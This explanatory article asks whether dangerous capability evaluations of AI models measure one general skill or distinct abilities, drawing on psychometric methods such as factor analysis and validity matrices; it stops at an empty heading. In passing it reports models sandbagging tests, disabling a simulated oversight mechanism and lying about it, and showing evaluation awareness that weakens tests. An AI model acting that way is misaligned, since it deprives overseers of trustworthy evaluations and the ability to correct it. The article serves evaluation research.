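# Do dangerous capability evaluations measure distinct capacities or one general skill?

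## What dangerous capability evaluations are meant to measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. Some evaluations test how a model could help a human attacker, for instance to break into a computer network or work with a pathogen. Others test what a model could do with little human direction, such as mislead its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts both kinds on one list: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and then manipulation, deception, AI research and "unconstrained autonomy".

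Most leading developers run dangerous capability evaluations on their own new models. They also bring in outside testers, though often only for short periods. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. They often set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous capability at which they must add protections.

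Developers generally treat each result as a separate finding. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, tracks a level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness" separately from its levels for machine-learning research. Yet the tests may overlap a good deal. *FUSE* (2026), a modular framework for this kind of testing, criticises earlier suites because many of them yield "independent measurements that cannot be combined into one profile". Someone who sees four worrying scores cannot tell whether they measure four distinct capabilities or the model's general capability each time.

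### Four abilities and a test of each

Four of the abilities on these lists bear directly on whether people could lose control of an AI system.

Self-reasoning is a model's ability to reason about itself and its circumstances and use the result in a task. *MISR* (2024) is a suite of tests for AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps). In one test, the agent must solve a series of arithmetic problems that takes more messages than its settings allow, so it can finish only if it first raises its own message limit. *MISR* also rebuilds two tasks from an earlier suite by Mary Phuong and colleagues (2024), one about the length of the agent's context and one about a safety filter, and adds easier versions with hints. A more recent test, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), examines whether an agent can judge when a task exceeds its own knowledge and so needs a tool. The ordinary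 pass rate does not register unnecessary tool calls, because a model can make them and still get the answer right.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with a prompt that tells the model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. It also draws on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 test suite by Laine and colleagues, to divide the ability into self-knowledge, recognition of context, and sensible action based on both. General knowledge about AI is not enough. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes third-party from first-party understanding, since a model may have learned a great deal about how developers test language models without applying any of it to itself. A model that does apply it, and can tell a test from real use, has evaluation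 awareness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) spells out the steps: a sender emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. The survey's definition doesn't require intent, but it excludes a fabricated fact from which the model gains nothing. In one test described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model is given questions from a dangerous capability evaluation and told that a high score may lead its developers to remove the capability. A model that then deliberately scores low is "sandbagging".

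Agentic competence is the ability to complete long, multi-step tasks with tools and without help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a benchmark by Kwa and colleagues (2025) that sorts software tasks by how long they take a human professional: seconds to answer a question, minutes to write a function, hours to implement a complex protocol. A model's score depends on how reliably it completes the tasks at each length.

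These definitions overlap. *AI Deception* treats perception of the world and of oneself, planning, and the ability to carry out a plan as preconditions of deceptive behaviour, so deception in this sense requires situational awareness and something close to agentic competence. The tests also mix the abilities. In another *MISR* task, the agent must speed up its own responses by finding and editing a configuration file, so a model that cannot find and edit files reliably will tend to fail however well it understands its situation. The four abilities should therefore show some correlation even if no general ability exists.

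### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the distinction between capability and propensity in one line: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it *tends* to do. The two behave differently as quantities, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, work out how. They begin with item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. In the version they use, a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability

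P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it climbs. Extra ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where A is a scaling constant. Success is now likely only when θ lies in the band between b₁ and b₂. Their example is a choice among $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability and $500 with 1% probability. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both lose by it.

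They then used prompts to shift the propensities of models from six families, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. The propensities were mild ones, such as risk aversion and introversion. The result supports the distinction between capability and propensity in principle, but leaves open how far it holds for deception in models that nobody has steered.

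Deception can be measured as a capability or as a propensity. To measure the capability, an evaluator instructs a model to mislead someone and counts how often that person ends up with a false belief. Measuring the propensity involves giving the model a goal and an opportunity to lie, without asking it to, and counting how often it lies anyway. Many experiments fall between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done, but the experimenters had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". This result shows that the models could do it, but is weaker evidence about how often they would do it under an ordinary instruction.

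Capability and propensity also distort measurements of each other. A model may fail to lie in a test because it tends towards honesty or because it cannot keep a false story straight. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate will do worse on a persuasion task, so it will appear less skilled than it is. The distinction between capability and propensity matters when asking whether evaluations measure one general skill, because general capability could plausibly raise every capability score, but there is no comparable reason for it to push every propensity in one direction.

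### Constructs and validity

Nobody can observe situational awareness or deception skill directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a property a construct, the social-science term for an unobserved thing that a test aims to measure. Construct validity is how well the test measures it. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea came from psychological testing, where researchers needed ways to check tests of properties, such as personality, that they could not verify directly.

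Suppose a teacher tests the same pupils' arithmetic twice, once with written word problems and once aloud. If both tests measure arithmetic, they should rank the pupils in much the same order. This agreement between different tests of one construct is called convergent validity. If the teacher adds a reading test, its ranking should resemble the two arithmetic rankings less than they resemble each other, which is called discriminant validity. If the word-problem ranking matches the reading ranking as closely as it matches the oral arithmetic ranking, the teacher has reason to suspect that the word problems measure reading as much as arithmetic. Psychologists lay out such comparisons in a grid called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the same two checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

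Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including agency, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it named, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study met their standard for a firm conclusion that a property was present. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", mainly because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it. Two other studies had positive results but had not separated self-knowledge from memorised text. This is a problem of discriminant validity, because a model that has memorised more will tend to do better on both a quiz about language models and a general knowledge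 exam.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a stronger claim, that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably. The two assessments differ partly because the report defines the ability only by observable outputs, while Uuk and colleagues want to know what produces them. Their review also stops at models from mid-2025. Since then, Apollo Research has found so much evaluation awareness in the written reasoning of Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The behaviour can therefore undermine other measurements, whatever causes it.

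### Three possible answers

It helps to write a model's score on a test as a sum:

score = (weight × general capability) + specific ability + error.

Each test has its own weight, which reflects how much it depends on general capability. The specific ability is how far the model's level on the targeted construct is above or below what its general capability would predict. The error covers luck and the effects of the test's particular format.

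If the tests measure one general skill, the specific term is close to zero. A model's rank on any one test can then be predicted from its rank on the others, apart from error, and a good coding benchmark would rank models by deception skill nearly as well as a deception test would. If the tests measure distinct capacities, the specific term is large and stable. A model that deceives better than its general skill predicts should do so again on a deception test with a different format. Without that repetition, an uneven profile might just be noise.

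Distinct capacities can still correlate. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, though they are different traits. Newer and larger models likewise tend to do better at most things. The important question is whether models still show different strengths and weaknesses after controlling for general capability.

A third possibility lies between these, with a strong general factor (a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation among tests) alongside smaller specific abilities. The size of the specific part is then the quantity of interest, and it may differ among the four abilities.

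*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes an argument that leans towards one general skill. Rules of inference do not depend on subject matter, so a step that is valid for premises about chemistry is equally valid for premises about the reasoner. The paper argues that a model that reasons better about the world will therefore reason better about itself, provided it starts with some true premises about itself. It concludes that no general method can improve a model's logical reasoning while provably preventing any gain in situational awareness. The argument does not establish how large that gain would be. A trained network may apply a rule more readily in one domain than in another, and two equally strong reasoners could differ a good deal in situational awareness if one was trained on more material about itself. The argument is therefore compatible with the middle answer.

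Uneven abilities are evidence for distinct capacities only if the unevenness differs from one model to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "jagged" abilities in leading systems, which answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. This unevenness is within each model. If every model has the same weak spots, the models rank in the same order on every test, and a single general skill could still explain that order.

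The answer affects which evaluations are worth running. Evaluations take staff time and require access to the model, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators typically get that access for days rather than weeks. If one general skill explains the scores, evaluators could run a few good general benchmarks and save the specialised suites for doubtful cases. If the capacities are distinct, skipping those suites would be dangerous, because evaluators could miss a model that has middling general scores but might be well ahead in deception.

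Evaluators also use one ability as a stand-in for another. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) judge that methods for detecting deception directly are too immature for high-stakes use, and propose situational awareness as a measurable precursor. Under their provisional rule, a model would be classed as an intolerable risk if it could tell evaluation from deployment at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, unless there were strong evidence that it was aligned. A model could reach that threshold without ever deceiving anyone. They worry more about the opposite error, in which a model that already recognises its tests answers such questions at random and keeps scoring 50% however aware it becomes.

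## How to test whether two evaluations measure the same thing

Raman and colleagues propose watching situational awareness as a precursor of deception, which assumes that models with more of one ability tend to have more of the other. The usual way to check this is to test the same set of models for both abilities and compute the correlation between the scores, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they show no linear trend.

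A high correlation between two tests can mean that they measure one construct, that they share a format, or that general capability raises both scores. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because two noisy tests will correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. Psychologists ran into these problems with tests of people, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their methods.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

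*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) calls every test a "trait-method unit" because it combines a trait, such as honesty, with a procedure, such as a questionnaire. Both affect the scores. Agreement between tests that comes from a shared procedure is a method effect. A researcher who measures one trait with one procedure cannot separate their effects, so Campbell and Fiske measure several traits with each of several procedures and put all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

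They look for four things in the table. Tests of one trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, which is convergent validity. These correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither trait nor method. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits tested by the same method, since otherwise the method affects scores more than the trait does. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. If honesty correlates more with courtesy than with poise in questionnaires, it should in interviews too.

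Many published tests failed. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and word-association scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably correlated with one another because children rate the classmates they like highly on everything. Someone who saw only the ratings could have mistaken those correlations for evidence that courteous children are also honest and hard-working.

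Of the examples Campbell and Fiske discuss, the closest to the question about AI is R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test. The test's parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states. Three of the subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task at 0.29 to 0.40. Because the social intelligence subtests tended to correlate less with one another than with the general ones, the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate dimension.

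An invented example shows how the method would work for AI models. Suppose an evaluator measures situational awareness (S) and deception skill (D), each by multiple-choice questions (1) and by an agentic task (2), and finds these correlations across models:

| | S1 | S2 | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2: awareness, agentic task | 0.45 | | |
| D1: deception, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| D2: deception, agentic task | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

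The two awareness tests correlate at 0.45 and the two deception tests at 0.40, so there is some convergent validity. Both figures also exceed the 0.35 and 0.30 between tests that differ in ability and format. But awareness and deception correlate at 0.70 when both tests are multiple choice and at 0.65 when both are agentic tasks. Format outweighs trait. (The comparison of patterns needs at least three traits, so it does not apply here.)

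Pairs of tests that share neither ability nor format correlate at 0.325 on average. The average is 0.425 for pairs that share only an ability and 0.675 for pairs that share only a format. If these influences are independent and add up, about 33% of the variance in scores comes from something common to all four tests, 35% from format and only 10% from the ability the test is named for. The remaining 22% or so is noise or specific to one test.

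An evaluator who tries only one combination of test formats can mistake an effect of format for a fact about the abilities. If they used multiple-choice questions for both awareness and deception, they would find the correlation of 0.70 and conclude that the two are nearly the same thing. If they instead measured deception with an agentic task, they would find 0.35 and conclude that the two are fairly distinct.

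Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the tester wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske remark that a response habit one tester doesn't want may be the trait another wants to measure, and they illustrate this by rearranging the social intelligence data. When they treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social or abstract content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary show some validity. In the invented example, someone measuring deception skill regards the agentic format as a nuisance, but its effect on the scores may well reflect agentic competence, which other evaluators want to measure.

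In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original method compares raw correlations, which include measurement error, and offers no formal significance tests. Statistical models with one factor for each trait and one for each method are the obvious replacement, but they often fail to reach a solution, even on data simulated to fit them. Marsh and colleagues instead use several indicators for each combination of trait and method, estimate correlations corrected for measurement error, and apply the original comparisons to them with standard errors. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 students, covering five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects.

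AI benchmarks rarely allow such a clean comparison. As *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* explains, benchmark designers do not vary format systematically across concepts, and they often define the concepts vaguely. The study therefore compares average correlations within and between groups of benchmarks, and analyzes format only in subsets where several concepts share several formats. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) split an observed result into trait, method and random error, and note that leaderboards with one score per model implicitly assume the method part is about zero.

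### Correcting for noise and for general capability

A noisy test correlates less with everything. The English psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction for this, which Spearman (1904) sets out in *General Intelligence*. If r_xy is the observed correlation between tests x and y, and r_xx and r_yy are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself (its reliability), then the correlation without noise is

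r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy).

Spearman checked the formula with a rifle target. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands, so each hit was an imperfect measurement of the number aimed at. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. The man's separate rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is the right result because they had aimed at the same bands.

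Without this correction, noise can make two evaluations look more distinct than they are. Agentic tasks take a long time to run, so an evaluator may run only a few per model and get an unreliable score. Suppose that in the invented example the multiple-choice tests have a reliability of 0.9 and the agentic tasks 0.7. The correction raises the correlations between tests of the same ability from 0.45 and 0.40 to 0.57 and 0.50. The correlations between tests of the same format rise to 0.78 and 0.93, so format still matters more than ability, and the two agentic tasks now look almost interchangeable.

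The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. Spearman warned that repeated measurements that share a constant error agree too closely, which makes the correction too small. Rerunning the same ten questions with fresh random seeds causes this problem, because any quirk of those questions recurs on every run. A second set of questions gives a less biased estimate.

The other common adjustment is for general capability. Partial correlation measures how far two tests agree once the analyst has removed what a third variable, g, predicts about each of them:

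r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg · r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

Suppose a deception test and an awareness test correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with a general capability score. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Subtracting this from 0.6 leaves 0.11, and dividing by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 gives a partial correlation of 0.22. The analyst gets the same answer by residualising, or subtracting from each test score the value that general capability predicts and then correlating the remainders. The analyst can also use model size or release date in place of the general capability score.

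This residual 0.22 could easily be an artefact. If the general capability score has a reliability of 0.8, controlling for it removes too little of the effect of general capability. The two tests would correlate with a noise-free general score at about 0.78, and the partial correlation would then be −0.03. If the general score comes from multiple-choice exams and the two tests are also multiple choice, controlling for it can instead remove too much, because it removes the effect of the shared format along with that of capability.

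Having few models also limits the test. With 30 models, a 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.16 to 0.54, so the data would be consistent with either no remaining relation or a substantial one. Even that interval assumes that the models are independent, and versions of the same base model are not independent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* deals with this by resampling whole model families when it estimates uncertainty.

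### Factors and components

Twelve tests have 66 correlations between them, too many to interpret pair by pair. Factor analysis tries to explain them all with a few unobserved variables. In the simplest version, the common-factor model, a single factor F contributes to every test:

score on test j = λ_j · F + u_j.

Here λ_j is the loading, which measures how strongly test j relates to the factor, and u_j is everything specific to that test, including noise. If the scores are standardized, the model implies that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

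This strong claim can be tested against data. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if a single factor explains all the correlations, multiplying the two within-pair correlations must give the same product for each split. In the invented example, the product is 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 when the tests are paired by ability, 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.46 when they are paired by format, and 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.11 when the paired tests share neither. Because these products differ, a single factor cannot explain the correlations.

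Principal component analysis summarises test scores without identifying what causes them. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between a cause and an index. Several thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises many measurements of economic success but does not cause that success. A principal component is a summary like the economic index, whatever the analyst calls it.

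Researchers often report the share of variance that the first component explains. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, this share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The formula follows from adding up the scores. The sum of k standardised scores has variance k + k(k − 1)r. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r out of a total variance of k. With 12 tests, the share is 81% when r = 0.79 and 52% when r = 0.48. The first component can therefore explain most of the variance even when the typical pair of tests is only moderately correlated, and it explains 50% when there are two uncorrelated tests. The percentage adds no information beyond the average correlation. When the correlations differ, using their average in the formula gives the minimum share.

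A common factor gives a more conservative figure than the first principal component because it counts only the variance that the tests share. If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.48, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the common factor explains 48%. The gap shrinks as the number of tests grows, to about four points with 12 tests.

Analysts also have to decide how many components to keep. One old rule keeps any component whose variance exceeds 1, the variance of a single standardised test. In John Horn's stricter method, parallel analysis, the analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of tests and models but no true correlations, and runs the same analysis on each. The analyst then keeps a component only if its variance exceeds that of the same-ranked component in the random data. This guards against keeping components that appear by chance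 because there are few models.

Neither rule shows what a component represents, and both can discard an important one. In the invented example, the first component has a variance of about 2.43, or 61% of the total. The second, which contrasts multiple-choice tests with agentic tasks, has a variance of 0.93. Both the old rule and parallel analysis discard it, the latter because the corresponding component of random data has a variance of about 1 or more. An analyst using either rule would report one dominant dimension and miss that format accounts for over a third of the variance in each test.

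The bifactor model is better suited to the possibility that general and specific abilities exist together. Each test loads on a general factor and also on one group factor, which only some of the tests share:

score = (general loading × G) + (group loading × group factor) + error.

The factors in a bifactor model are uncorrelated by construction, so a group factor for deception represents whatever deception tests have in common beyond general capability. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects test scores only through the group factors. A bifactor analysis of AI models needs at least three tests of each ability, because two tests give only one correlation from which to estimate two group loadings. Those tests also need to differ in format. If all three deception tests are agentic tasks and no other tests are, the "deception" factor may reflect the agentic format rather than deception.

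### Why a general factor need not be one ability

Tests of human mental ability nearly always correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. When all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes Van Bork and colleagues, who argue that any positive manifold will support a general factor model whether or not a general factor exists. The invented example shows that this is not always true of a model with a single factor, but it is a fair warning about models that combine a general factor with others. Psychologists have proposed very different explanations for the positive correlations.

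Spearman proposed that all intellectual activity shares a single function. He compared village schoolchildren's ability to discriminate pitch, light and weight with other people's gradings of their intelligence. On average, the sensory measures correlated with the gradings at 0.38, the gradings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory measures correlated with one another at 0.25. After he corrected for noise, the correlation between what the sensory measures shared and what the gradings shared was about 1. Spearman concluded that a "General Intelligence" exists and that it coincides with a general power of discrimination.

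Spearman's data contained exceptions. Latin translation and grammar correlated with French prose and dictation at 0.59, and at only 0.86 after correction, so each language involved something specific that the general function did not explain. Spearman also left the nature of that function open, calling it a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

Godfrey Thomson, an educational psychologist, used dice to show how much that parenthesis mattered. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he represented ten mental tests by ten overlapping sets of dice. A "boy's" score on a test was the total of its dice, so two tests correlated to the extent that they shared dice. For example, a test with 20 dice and another with 21 shared five, which gave an expected correlation of 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to a single test and the other 36 each belonged to several,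 but none to more than five of the ten.

Thomson and some students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, to simulate testing a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor. The criterion requires the columns of the correlation table to be proportional to one another, and a value of 1 means a perfect match. The dice scored 1.04, and 1.01 on a more stringent version. They met the criterion even though no die contributed to more than half the tests. Thomson calculated that distinguishing his arrangement from a true general factor would take more than a thousand subjects, and few sets of AI safety results include close to that many. He insisted that his result left open whether general ability exists.

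Dangerous capability evaluations could correlate with one another even if no single skill entered into all of them. A multiple-choice test of situational awareness and a written test of deception both require a model to follow a long scenario. The deception test and an agentic task both require it to keep its actions consistent over time, and the agentic task and a self-reasoning test may both require it to edit files. Each of these pairs would then correlate because its two tests share a requirement.

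Thomson later developed the idea into a "sampling" theory, in which each test uses a random sample of many small mental elements, or "bonds". Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that this is general intelligence under another name, because a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability. In Thomson's formulas, the proportion of bonds that a test uses also plays the same role as its loading on the general factor. The objection has force against the later theory but less against Thomson's 1916 dice model, in which no element could contribute to more than five tests. For AI models, the useful question is therefore whether the shared elements contribute to all the tests or only to overlapping groups of them.

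A third account needs no shared elements at all. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrow a model from ecology in which species help one another to grow. They suppose that mental abilities do the same, as when a better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies and good strategies make better use of memory. They call this mutualism. Each ability x_i grows at a rate a_i towards a limit K_i of its own, with help of strength M_ij from each other ability x_j:

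dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i.

An ability stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus whatever the other abilities add: x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j.

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were independent and the abilities did not help each other, the final levels did not correlate. When the limits were still independent but each ability helped every other (every M_ij was 0.05), the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single-factor model fitted well. This happens because each ability settles at (K_i + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)/1.05, where K_i is that ability's own limit. Some people have a larger sum by chance, and this raises all their abilities. Two people can have the same sum, one through an excellent memory and the other through good language, so equal general scores need not reflect an equal amount of any one thing.

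The simulation also included a version of Spearman's explanation, in which the limits were correlated and the abilities did not strengthen one another. The results looked nearly the same. In special cases the two models imply identical correlations, so data from a single round of testing cannot distinguish them, but repeated testing can. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. The counterpart in a language model would be transfer between skills during training. Evidence for it would have to come from checkpoints of one model over time, which a leaderboard of finished models does not include.

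The positive manifold may also reflect a common cause outside the abilities, and for AI models the obvious candidate is the scale of training. Developers who spend more on computation train larger models on more text, which may improve dozens of separate skills at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes the omission of scale its main objection to applying human factor models to AI. People have no counterpart to a parameter count that predicts performance on nearly everything, so the human models leave it out, and the general factor they extract from AI scores tends to be a proxy for model size. The thesis instead uses a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores with some measurement error.

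If the correlation between two evaluations falls after residualising on model size, the fall does not show whether they measure one general ability or separate skills. Scale may have improved separate skills, or it may have produced a general ability that drives every score. In the second case, subtracting the effect of size also removes much of that ability, so the correlation falls either way. A correlation that persists is more informative because it points to something shared among models of the same size, though this may be a common format or training recipe.

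Training a model to improve one skill can help distinguish the four explanations in ways that correlations cannot. Suppose extra training makes a model better at deception tasks. If the training raised a single general ability, every other score should rise too. Under Thomson's account, only scores on tests that use the improved elements should rise. Under mutualism, other scores should rise later, as further training lets other skills build on the improved one. If the skills are separate and scale merely improved them in parallel, the other scores should stay the same.

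### From differences between models to the inside of one model

A factor describes how models differ from one another, and it may not correspond to anything inside a single model. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) accept that an unobserved variable may cause the differences between people's scores, but argue that this causal relation does not apply to an individual. A claim about an individual requires a model of the processes within that person. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues apply this to intelligence research, arguing that one general factor in the scores does not imply one general intelligence module in the brain.

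The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to so sharp a separation, arguing that a variable can be a cause only if it can make a difference within an individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits this argument with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these statistical models are. Both positions are reasons not to infer the structure of a mind directly from a table of correlations.

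Two imaginary cases show that correlations between scores across models can misrepresent what the tests have in common within each model. In the first, every model has entirely separate mechanisms for situational awareness and deception, but developers with larger budgets improve both. The scores will show a strong general factor despite the separate mechanisms. In the second, every test requires understanding written English, and all the models understand it equally well. This ability is as general as any a model could have, but no factor will represent it, because an ability in which the models do not differ contributes nothing to the correlations.

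The second case also shows that a factor depends on which models the analyst includes. Campbell and Fiske caution that a sample with a narrow range on a trait will lower every correlation involving that trait. Suppose general capability accounts for 79% of the variance in each of 12 tests, so that any two correlate at 0.79. The analyst then drops the weakest and strongest models until the standard deviation of general capability is half what it was. The variance due to general capability falls to a quarter, from 0.79 to about 0.20, while the other 0.21 of each test's variance stays the same. Any two tests now correlate at about 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance drops from 81% to a little over half, even though the tests and the remaining models haven't changed.

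The composition of the sample matters as well as its range. If 40 of 50 models on a leaderboard are modified versions of two base models, most of the correlations will reflect differences between those two base models. Adding a group of models trained specifically in step-by-step reasoning might create a new "reasoning" factor.

An analyst should therefore choose models to suit the decision. A developer who wants to know whether a new frontier model needs its own deception test needs the correlations among models of roughly similar capability. A leaderboard that also includes very small models will usually show a larger general factor, but much of it may come from the gap between small and large models, which doesn't help much in telling frontier models apart.

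## Factor analyses of general benchmark scores

Factor analysis needs a large table of models' scores on the same tests. Such tables exist mainly for general benchmarks, which are public tests of skills such as exam knowledge, arithmetic and coding. Researchers who have analysed these tables agree that scores on nearly all the benchmarks correlate positively. They disagree about how many factors explain the correlations, with answers including one, three and eight.

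### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, ran the first analysis of this kind, using the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). Together, the three explained 82% of the variance.

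Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could still underlie all three. But models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which a single general skill could not explain. Language modelling is a special case, though, because its tasks measure how well a model predicts raw text, and instruction tuning deliberately trains the model to do something else.

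Two of the tests on the reasoning factor have more to do with safety than with reasoning. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common false beliefs, correlated at 0.92 with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.97 with GSM8K and at 0.96 with TruthfulQA. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these correlations don't show that truthfulness and lack of bias are distinct from skill at arithmetic.

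However, the figures depend on very few models. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average. The next-highest model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 were below average. The two InstructGPT models account for nearly 80% of the variance in reasoning scores, so any two tests on which they did unusually well would correlate strongly. Burnell and colleagues found three factors again when they reanalyzed the same 29 models with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples.

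Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. They started with 3,862 language models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They expected 12 tests to group into four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. This four-ability model failed because it gave two of the abilities negative residual variances, and a variance cannot be negative.

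Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. The final bifactor model had a general factor, a smaller factor for the reading and knowledge tests, and three pairs of tests that could also correlate for other reasons. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. In people, it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

Some of that strength may come from the narrow range of tests. Nine of the 12 scores came from sections of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the three scores for subject knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. But two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics section correlated at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the table, and each correlated more strongly with a European history exam, at 0.62 and 0.51. Spearman's correction for noise raises the 0.35 only to about 0.44.

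Convergent validity fails here even for school mathematics. The models averaged 33% and 31% on the two sets, where guessing gives 25%, so many of them could hardly do the questions. Their scores may reflect habits such as favouring one answer letter. Such habits are consistent across questions, so the correction for noise does not remove their effect.

### Why the number of factors varies

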